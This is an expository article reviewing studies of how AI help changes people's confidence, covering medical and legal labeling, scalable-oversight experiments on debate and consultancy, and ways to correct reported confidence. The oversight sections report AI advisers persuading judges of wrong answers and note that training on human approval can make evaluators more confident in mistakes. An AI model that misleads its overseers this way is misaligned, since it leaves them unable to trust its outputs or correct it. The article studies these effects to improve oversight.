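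In *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, nine readers reported on 15 lymphoma cases with and without an AI's outlines of the disease. Their median confidence that they had identified the disease was 7 out of 10 without the outlines and 8 with them, and it rose significantly even in cases where the outlines missed disease or marked healthy tissue. Readers trusted the outlines less when the outlines missed disease, giving them a median rating of 6 instead of 8, so they became more confident in their own reading even though they had noticed a problem with the AI. Their higher confidence may have been justified, because the AI's errors didn't harm the content of 91% of the reports on those cases.

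Legal studies of pre-annotation have focused on agreement and speed, and none seems to have recorded how sure people were of each label. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2023) had law students confirm or reject GPT's labels for sentences in court opinions, then compared GPT's labels and the students' decisions with reference labels. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes work by Gray and colleagues in which suggestions made annotation faster without harming the results, and experts didn't rely on them completely.

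### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Inflated confidence is especially harmful when a project uses confidence ratings to choose which items to review. Suppose the expert and the AI with shared errors from the fracture example label 1,000 items. They agree on 790, and both are wrong on 120 of those. The expert always keeps their own answer, and the project reviews any label with less than 90% confidence.

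| | Calibrated expert | Expert who ignores shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when the AI agrees | 85% | 92% |
| Labels that skip review | 0 | 790 |
| Wrong labels among them | 0 | 120 |

The project has to review all of the calibrated expert's labels, which is a lot of work but correct by the project's own standard. For the other expert, it reviews only the 210 labels that disagree with the AI's. Even if the reviewers correct every mistake in those, 12% of the final labels will still be wrong, each with the same mistake the AI made. A model trained on these labels would learn those mistakes, and a test based on them would score the AI's errors as correct.

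A project that can check only 210 labels would miss these errors even with a calibrated expert, because it would first check the labels on which the expert and the AI disagree. That order is right, since the expert is wrong on 62% of those labels and only 15% of the rest. But an expert who was unsure of an answer may become more confident when the AI suggests the same one. In Maron and colleagues' study, this happened to dermatologists on images that they and the program both got wrong. Some of those images might have been sent for review based on the confidence ratings the dermatologists gave before seeing the program's answer.

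Adding reviewers may not help if they all see the AI's suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers knew the right answers and had planted errors. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts. If three people each have a 31% chance of catching an error of that kind, the majority will accept it 77% of the time, compared with 69% for one person.

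Beck and colleagues didn't ask people how confident they were, but they recorded how long people took. People spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether their answer was right or wrong, so a labeling project couldn't have used time spent to find the mistakes.

Clinicians who label eye images for the system in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* always start from the AI's suggestion, and two of them must review any flagged case. The paper acknowledges that clinicians may accept confident but wrong suggestions, and leaves measuring how often this happens to future work.

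People can also share an error that an AI doesn't make. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI pointed out the mistake. A project that reviewed only disagreements among the raters would have missed it.

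## Confidence of people who judge AI answers with AI help

Developers also ask people to judge what AI systems write, and use the verdicts to train and test those systems. These overseers rate a chatbot's reply, check its facts or decide which of two answers is right. The job gets harder when the system is more capable than the overseer, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. One proposed solution is to give the overseer AI help. If nobody else can check the verdict, the overseer's confidence is one of the few signs of whether to rely on it, and AI help may change that confidence as well as the verdict.

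### Non-experts with a chat model

In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chat model far weaker than current ones. They wanted participants who knew less than the model, so that the experiment would resemble supervising more capable systems. For each of two tasks, they hired five people and excluded from the results the one who did far better than the others without help. The remaining four each answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 alone.

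One task used MMLU, which consists of exam questions on specialist subjects. The other used QuALITY, which consists of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story. For each answer in either task, they chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a guess among four options) to 100%.

| | MMLU alone | MMLU with model | QuALITY alone | QuALITY with model |
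|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 75.4% | 48.6% | 76.8% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −3 points | +5 points | −11 points | −2 points |
| Calibration error | 6 points | 12 points | 17 points | 7 points |

Help from an AI model made people much more accurate on both the exam questions and the stories, and more accurate than the model alone. But it made their calibration worse on the exam questions and better on the stories.

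Most of this difference seems to come from how well people's confidence matched their accuracy when they worked alone. With AI help, confidence rose eight or nine points more than accuracy on both tasks. People working alone on the stories had underestimated themselves by about 11 points, so the extra confidence brought them close to their actual accuracy. On the exam questions they had been only slightly underconfident, so a similar amount of extra confidence made them overconfident.

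People could also check the model's claims about a story, which probably made their answers more accurate. They often asked it for a quotation and then looked for the passage. On the exam questions they had less to check against, and Bowman and colleagues saw them accept false claims that sounded plausible. But checking doesn't seem to have reduced overconfidence, because people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by at least as much on the stories as on the exam questions.

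The calibration errors are unreliable. Bowman and colleagues averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the five confidence levels without weighting by the number of answers, so a level that people rarely chose counted as much as a common one. With ten answers at a level, chance alone can easily produce a gap of ten points. The averages for confidence and accuracy are more reliable because each is based on about 400 answers.

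All participants also worked with the model before working without it. Losing its help may have made them less confident, as it did the endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study. If so, the rise in confidence would look larger than it was.

Participants saw the right answer after every question. Their accuracy on the assisted questions rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half to the second, but the feedback let them learn how often they and the model were wrong. Li and Steyvers showed that people can use it to discount an overconfident AI. Overseers don't get this feedback when their questions have no known answers, so the five points of overconfidence on the exam questions may be close to a best case.

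Bowman and colleagues deliberately studied people without the relevant expertise, so their results have little relevance to a cardiologist checking an AI's answers on heart disease, and more to one checking its answers on tax law.

### Groups that were 99% sure

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities they had given to each option. This pushes confidence up fast.

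With the model's help, the group's confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 exam questions and 89 story questions. If that confidence had been accurate, there would have been about one mistake in each set. There were about 16 mistakes on the exam questions (81% correct) and 11 on the story questions (88% correct).

As with labellers who follow one AI's suggestions, the combined figure was too high because these four had all consulted the same model. The 99% answers were also barely more accurate than the rest. Overall, the groups were right on 78% of the exam questions and 86% of the story questions. A developer who accepted the 99% answers and rechecked the others would have missed most of the mistakes.

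### One adviser or two

An overseer who consults a single model gets only the information that model provides. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer. That answer is wrong in about half the sessions.

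Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both with questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judges couldn't read the story. They saw only the advisers' arguments and the short quotations the advisers picked, and gave a probability for each of two possible answers. Nineteen people took part as advisers and judges: 12 members of New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. In some sessions, GPT-4 was the adviser.

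| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Judges were best calibrated in human debate, but in all four settings they were overconfident when they stated more than 90% confidence. In human debates, the answers they gave with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, not much better than the 84% for all answers.

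The judges had good reasons to report their confidence honestly. Each session earned them a score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge gets the best average score by stating what they believe. The judges competed on a leaderboard, could see the score each outcome would bring, and learned the right answer after every session.

Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who is right 74% of the time and always says 74% would average about −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. Judges in human consultancy were also right 74% of the time, but they averaged −1.24, and the penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. Their confident mistakes cancelled out everything they had gained from being right more often than chance. Judges in human debate averaged −0.89, which is better than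 they would have scored by saying 50% and stopping at once.

Consultancy is hard to judge partly because being persuaded is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge in 40% of their sessions, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones did so in about 88%. In 100 sessions, half of them with honest consultants, judges would accept 44 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and reject 30 wrong answers and 6 right ones. A judge who accepts the consultant's answer should therefore be about 69% confident in that decision, and one who rejects it about 83% confident. I suspect few people would feel more confident after rejecting an expert's answer than after accepting one.

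Michael and colleagues did not assign sessions to the four settings at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy and AI advisers only in the summer, so the settings differed in who took part and how much practice the judges had. GPT-4 was also less convincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those sessions, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Newer models may behave more like the human debaters.

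In another experiment with QuALITY stories, judges of AI debates were underconfident. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between language models and 78% after consultancy, and were better calibrated after debate. In debates that judges only read, without asking questions, answers given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. These were 65% of all answers, so the rest must have been right about 77% of the time. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy here, unlike in the groups that were 99% sure.

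The two experiments' results may differ because the researchers chose judges and measured confidence differently. Khan and colleagues trained 30 annotators and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well. These judges had no feedback during the test, so feedback can't explain their caution. But their confidence scale stopped at 95%, and Michael and colleagues found overconfidence at the top of the scale.

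The judges in both experiments had the skill to understand the text but didn't have access to it. The nearest professional equivalent is someone who has to settle a dispute from excerpts that the parties have chosen. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident despite their experience of competitive debating, but a specialist who can open the full case file can check the advisers' claims against it, which these judges couldn't do.

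### Judges who already have an opinion

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 members of the public who already had views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then questioned either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and answered again.

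| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |

People's first answers scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%. Debate improved their scores to slightly better than 0.250, while consultancy made them much worse, raising them by 0.069 (higher is worse). The small drop in accuracy after consultancy explains only about 0.003 of that rise, and the rest comes from confidence that matched accuracy less well. After debate, a little over half of the improvement came from better accuracy and the rest from confidence that matched accuracy more closely.

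Some of the harm came from people becoming more confident in wrong answers without changing them. Among people with mainstream beliefs who started with a wrong answer and kept it, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy and by 10 after debate. In both settings, overconfidence was worst above 80% confidence.

The comparison favours debate because the debate judges were practised and hand-picked. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited 51 of the same people to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. They were hardly more accurate to begin with, but careful people may get more out of an argument. Practice and selection don't explain why confidence got so much worse within the consultancy sessions.

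In the October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited non-experts through the survey platform Prolific. Each person judged only one pair of statements about a scientific or technical topic, such as supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion. People chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after a debate or consultancy, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser.

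| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |

Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points, the largest rise in the study, without improving accuracy. 41 people were right before it and 39 afterwards, a difference well within chance. If a rating of 73 counts as 73%, overconfidence rose from 6 points to 25. This conversion is rough, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Still, people who are right about half the time on two-option questions have little room to be underconfident, so a 16-point rise is hard to justify.

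After debate, accuracy rose by more than confidence, and the gap between them shrank from 17 points to 10. I would put less weight on this result because the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps by bad luck, so part of its gain could be a return to normal. Its final accuracy of 57.6% also isn't clearly better than guessing with only 92 people.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether confidence could identify the more accurate verdicts. In a larger pool of people who had judged debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 27.6% of the total. Even in this high-confidence group, people were overconfident by at least ten points on average. Weighting votes by confidence made little difference. Of 72 groups of three judges, 47 were right with weighted votes and 45 with a simple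 majority.

Some judges then discussed the debate with each other in a chat room. Among the 50 who had started with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy stayed at 48% during the discussion while average confidence rose from 63 to 68. Heath and Gonzalez found much the same pattern in 1995 without AI.

Developers don't normally tell models to defend wrong answers, but Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of what can happen when developers train models on human ratings, which reward an answer for seeming right. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval can make evaluators more confident in wrong answers.

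It's unclear how much a one-sided case would inflate an expert's confidence. An epidemiologist would start with far more accurate beliefs about COVID-19 than these participants and would know what evidence a consultant had left out. Wrong suggestions from GPT-5 rarely misled the kidney specialists and other participants in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, but the trial didn't test deliberate persuasion.

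### Fact-checking with evidence instead of verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's output help raters check facts. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels (accurate or inaccurate). The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

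The AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone.

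On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, though, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore had people judge these 280 and kept the AI's verdict on the rest. They randomly varied what the raters saw alongside the sentences, using ten separate groups of about 72 people each.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
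|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure in the table isn't published but can be calculated from the others. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much. They did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

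Raters still relied too much on the AI when they saw its confidence along with its reasoning and verdict. The confidence figures for these sentences were all low, at 62% or below, and the display also described them in words. But when the AI was wrong, the odds that a rater judged the sentence correctly were only about half as high as without help. Raters also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without the reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, the drop in their odds of being right was not statistically significant.

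Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, showing raters the AI's best case for each verdict side by side. Raters' accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from when they worked alone. They didn't overrely on the AI, but they learned nothing useful from it. Many may have ignored the arguments, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and raters had about twice as much to read as with any other kind of help.

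Hiding the verdict made sense on these sentences because the AI was so often wrong. Compared with evidence alone, the reasoning and verdict added about 7 points when the AI was right and took away about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, showing everything would be better wherever the AI was right more than about three quarters of the time. The researchers likewise observed that some other kinds of help did better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident.

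Jain and colleagues say that showing raters the evidence alone led to more appropriate trust. They inferred this from raters' accuracy and didn't ask how reliable raters thought the AI was. They asked raters how confident they were in each rating, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", but left the answers out of the analysis. We therefore don't know whether the raters who followed wrong verdicts were also surer of them, as people were after consultancy. Comparing raters' confidence on the sentences the AI got wrong, with and without its verdict, would test this directly, and the data already exist.

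The researchers labeled each sentence by a majority vote of its raters, counting ties as "inaccurate", and did not take the raters' confidence into account. They used only the AI's confidence, to choose which sentences people would check.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of unaided raters gave an accuracy of 89.3% on the full set. Using raters who saw evidence instead raised this to 91.3%. Some of that increase probably came from practice, because the assisted votes came from a later round open to people who had already taken part, while the unaided votes came from the first round. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gains might be smaller on a new set.

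A final round of experiments, with more practiced raters from the same pool, gives the best hint of how experts would respond. Working alone, these raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, evidence no longer gave them a significant advantage, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. These raters were still not professional fact-checkers, but a professional who already knows how to find good sources would presumably gain even less from the AI's search results and lose more by adopting its doubtful verdicts.

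## Ways to keep reported confidence tied to accuracy

When raters adopt a doubtful AI verdict, they may also report too much confidence in it. A project can try to prevent this before raters see the AI's output, while the output is on the screen, or through training. It can also correct the reported numbers afterwards.

### Recording an answer before the AI's appears

The simplest precaution is to ask experts for an answer and a confidence rating before they see the AI's output. The AI's output for that case can't have influenced this first answer, so it shows whether an expert whose final answer matches the AI's kept their own answer or adopted the AI's. Kept answers can be more reliable than adopted ones. In the fracture example with shared errors, 85% of kept answers were right, compared with 62% of adopted ones. The first rating also records doubts that the AI's agreement might remove,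 so a project can still recheck those items.

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's protects less against influence that builds up over many cases. Participants in Li and colleagues' study always answered first, but their confidence still drifted towards the AI's, although less so when they got feedback. After months of working with an AI, an expert's "unaided" ratings may therefore differ from those they would have given before. People may also put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming, as may have happened in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial.

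Committing to an answer first does not reliably stop people from following bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier experiments on interfaces that withhold information or make people decide first. In one-off decisions, these interfaces reduced automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion too readily) more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373), three such methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. People can also stick too closely to their own first answer. Campagner and colleagues (2026) identified this "self-anchoring", as well as automation bias, across four medical studies with 330 clinicians.

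### Showing the AI's record on similar cases

An AI that is right in 80% of cases overall may be right in 95% of one kind of case and 60% of another. Suppose an expert is 75% confident, the AI disagrees, and the two make errors independently. If the expert knows only the overall figure, their confidence should fall to 43% and they should switch. If they know that the AI is right in 95% of similar cases, their confidence should fall to 14%. If they know that it is right in only 60%, their confidence should fall to 67% and they should keep their answer.

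Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, recommend giving physicians this kind of information. They cite a study of 272 participants in which telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them its record on similar cases did. The participants weren't physicians. The study appears to be the one in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which recruited US adults through Prolific. Participants predicted whether people in a census dataset earned more than $80,000, first on 10 practice profiles and then on 40 more.

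The AI classified 32 of the 40 profiles correctly. One group of participants worked without it, and four groups saw its prediction with different extra information. To show the AI's record on similar cases, the researchers trained a second model to sort profiles into clusters by where the AI tended to make mistakes, then displayed the share of each cluster that the AI had classified correctly. They chose the 40 profiles so that this share and the AI's stated confidence were suitably low on half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high on the other half.

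| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI's error, figures low | Followed the AI's error, figures high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 63% | 84% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 70% | 88% |
| Prediction and AI's confidence | 82.5% | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 48% | 91% |

The last two columns are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the published statistical models. They cover the same AI errors in every row, including the rows for people who didn't see the figures.

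Case-by-case information helped people reject the AI's errors when the figure shown was low, but made them more likely to accept its errors when the figure was high. The 2025 results don't support Gurney and colleagues' statement that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". In that situation, people who saw the record followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw its confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

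The evidence that the record works better than a statement of overall accuracy is also weak. Accuracy in those two groups differed by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Behzad and colleagues instead compared each group with the people who had no AI, whom they had recruited separately rather than assigned at random. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, so they could discover that the AI was right about 80% of the time.

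Behzad and colleagues didn't measure people's confidence in their own answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the record improved it. An interface can also show only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, which helped Jain and colleagues' raters on difficult sentences.

### Prompts, bets and feedback

Information about the AI is most useful to people who also know how accurate they are. People seem to consult their own confidence when the AI disagrees with them. In an unplanned analysis of 206 such disagreements, involving 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 out of 5, and 35.9% when it was 5. If their confidence doesn't match their accuracy, people will switch to the AI's answer in the wrong cases.

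Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, made an early attempt to calibrate people's confidence before they worked with an AI. They first compared three methods, with no AI involved, among 241 online participants who predicted incomes:

- **Prompts:** before rating their confidence, people named features of the profile that favoured the other answer and gave the most likely reason they might be wrong.
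- **Bets:** people bet up to 10 coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth $1.
- **Feedback:** people made 20 extra predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a summary comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

Prompts and feedback lowered people's expected calibration error (ECE) compared with a control group, but bets did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that losing coins may not have motivated people enough. The betting rules also didn't reward people for reporting their exact confidence, because anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong gains most on average by betting all 10 coins, whether they are 55% or 95% sure. In contrast, the scores in Michael and colleagues' debate experiment rewarded judges for stating their exact confidence.

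People found the prompts more mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group had the worst calibration, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people given prompts or feedback rated theirs. People's own impressions of their calibration are therefore a poor way to decide who needs training.

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback with 117 other participants, who worked with an AI that displayed its confidence. Participants who received feedback reported confidence that matched their accuracy more closely (a lower ECE), and they were more accurate both before and after seeing the AI's advice. They were less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but no better at avoiding its mistakes.

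When people who had received feedback disagreed with the AI, they more often went with the more confident judgment, whether it was their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but they made more errors than the control group when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. If the profiles matched those in the first experiment, as the description suggests, the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right on 7 of the 20 profiles, even though it was calibrated.

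Practice could explain much of the benefit. The feedback group made 20 extra predictions and saw the right answers, while the control group had only a few demonstration tasks. If practice made people more accurate and their confidence stayed the same, an overconfident group's expected calibration error (ECE) would fall even if no one had learned to judge their own accuracy. The share of overconfident answers did not fall significantly. Twenty answers are also too few to show someone how well calibrated they are, since a person who is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90%.

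The method requires items with known answers. It takes little extra time, adding 20 predictions to a session of about 20 minutes, but its benefit for professionals is doubtful. Chen and Liu gave clinicians feedback on their performance and found no significant improvement in how well they did with an AI. Maier and colleagues gave notes to people practising fractions and also found no measurable improvement in their self-assessment.

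### Learning from an AI that understates its confidence

Another kind of training follows Li and colleagues' suggestion of giving overconfident people a less confident AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026), a preregistered experiment, tested this with 300 online participants with no expertise in the task. They judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

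Participants judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's output after each, and finally 180 without answers or AI output. Everyone saw output from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but each of three groups saw it in a different form. One saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for most cells. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

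| Display | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | about the same | 3.0 points |
| Verdict only | 0.067 | about the same | 2.6 points |

Calibration error here is the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration. It improved only in the group that saw the overcautious probabilities. According to the paper's model of their judgments, an average participant in this group who reported 90% confidence was right about 65% of the time at the start and about 77% at the end.

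The differences between the groups in accuracy gains could be due to chance. Participants also didn't learn which cells deserved more confidence. They seem to have become more cautious overall, as if they had picked up the AI's general level of certainty. This supports Li and colleagues' view that people imitate an AI's confidence. The AI gave the same verdicts in all three groups, so if participants had judged their own accuracy by how often it agreed with them, the groups should have changed in the same way.

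The method worked because the participants were badly overconfident to start with. An overcautious AI could make underconfident people's calibration worse. The experiment covered one visual task, one AI and one session averaging 56 minutes. It didn't include experts or test whether the improvement lasted.

An AI that understates its confidence may also be a poor adviser during real work. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites research in which people made better decisions with an AI's help when its advice was more extreme. The paper recommends keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and openly labelling any version adjusted for training. It also notes that in conventional calibration training, a trainer often needs 100 or more answers from each person to estimate how miscalibrated they are.

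### Correcting the reported numbers

A project can also correct experts' confidence ratings after they give them. Suppose an expert answers test items with known answers, and 75% of the answers they give with 90% confidence are right. The project can then treat this expert's 90% ratings as 75%.

The number of test answers determines how precise this correction is. If a is the share that are right and n is the number of answers at that confidence level, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

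margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

Suppose an expert gives 75 answers at 90% confidence and gets about 75% of them right. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the expert's true accuracy at that rating could be anywhere from 65% to 85%. With 300 such answers, the margin is about 5 points. If the expert uses the 90% rating a third of the time, collecting 300 such answers takes about 900 test items.

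A formula that uses every confidence level at once can make better use of the test items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, used this one:

corrected log-odds = α × reported log-odds + β

If α is 0.5 and β is 0, a reported 80% becomes 67%, 90% becomes 75%, and 99% becomes 91%. The formula works only if a person's errors roughly follow this pattern.

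Epping and colleagues tested the correction on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Workers estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts. The platform already mixes in images with known answers to score its workers, so the correction didn't require a separate test. The researchers corrected individual workers' estimates and the crowd's combined estimates. Correcting the combined estimates substantially improved their accuracy and calibration, and models trained on the corrected labels were better calibrated too. However, the workers had no AI advice.

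A test should contain the same mix of cases as ordinary work. Suppose half of a reader's test X-rays show a fracture, and the reader is right 75% of the time when they report one with 90% confidence. If only a fifth of ordinary X-rays show a fracture and the reader judges them the same way, these reports will be right only 43% of the time.

People may also judge differently when the mix of cases changes. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of blasts when only a tenth of the cells were blasts, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. On DiagnosUs, workers missed fewer blasts when half of the images with feedback showed a blast, even though only a fifth of the ordinary images did. A balanced set of feedback images may therefore be better for training people, but a project that uses it to correct their confidence has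 to adjust for the difference between that set and the ordinary images.

### Separate corrections for agreement and disagreement

When experts receive AI advice, one correction for each confidence level isn't enough. Suppose an expert always keeps their first answer and reports 90% confidence on 400 test items after seeing the AI's verdict.

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
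| AI agrees | 300 | 255 | 85% | 4 points |
| AI disagrees | 100 | 45 | 45% | 10 points |
| All | 400 | 300 | 75% | 4 points |

Treating every reported confidence of 90% as 75% would be right on average but 30 points too high when the AI disagrees with the expert. If the project used this correction and reviewed only answers with a corrected confidence below 60%, it would skip all 100 answers where the AI disagreed, and 55 of those are wrong. If it corrected confidence separately for agreements and disagreements, it would review exactly those 100.

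Separate corrections also improve resolution, because they use the AI's verdict to distinguish between answers the expert rated the same. They need more test items, since disagreements are less common. This project would need about 380 disagreements, or roughly 1,500 test items in all, to get the margin for disagreements down to 5 points. It can't save time by planting AI errors, because the expert would then be right in a larger share of disagreements than in ordinary work.

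An expert who sometimes switches to the AI's answer needs another confidence correction for those cases. The project can identify them only if it recorded the expert's first answers.

The project also has to redo the corrections when the AI changes. Suppose the AI in the fracture example with shared errors improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, and the share of cases where both it and the expert are wrong falls from 12% to 5%. The expert alone is still right 75% of the time. But the expert's first answer is now right in 93% of the cases where the AI agrees, up from 85%, and in 20% of the cases where it disagrees, down from 38%. The old corrections would therefore make the expert look far too reliable when the two disagree.

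If the project has kept unaided answers to its test items, it can run the new AI on those items and recalculate these percentages without using any expert time. But it still needs some new assisted answers, because experts may report different confidence, or switch more readily, once they notice that the AI has improved.

### When nobody has the right answers

A project can't correct experts' confidence in this way if nobody knows which answers are right. This is often the case in research, where experts have to choose between ideas before anyone has tried them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied such choices to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

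Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores and confidence. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
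|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement with the other pair overall, but agreement on comparisons rated with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. Strong confidence therefore seems to have become a better guide to agreement, though each figure is based on only about 70 comparisons and the rise could be due to chance. Discussion made people more confident in Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, but it doesn't seem to have had that general effect on the researchers, since strong ratings made up about a fifth of the comparisons both before and after.

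For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other with strong confidence. They estimated that other researchers would favor the same proposal 77% of the time. For many pairs, no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. Claude Fable 5, the best AI model they tested, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

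Baig and colleagues call the 77% an estimate of human accuracy, but it measures agreement. Suppose two experts are each right with probability a and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

If two equally accurate experts answer yes-or-no questions, do better than chance and make mistakes independently, agreeing 77% of the time means that each is right about 87% of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree just as often and each be right only half the time, with both right in 38.5% of cases and both wrong in another 38.5%. The agreement rate alone can't show which accuracy figure is closer to the truth.

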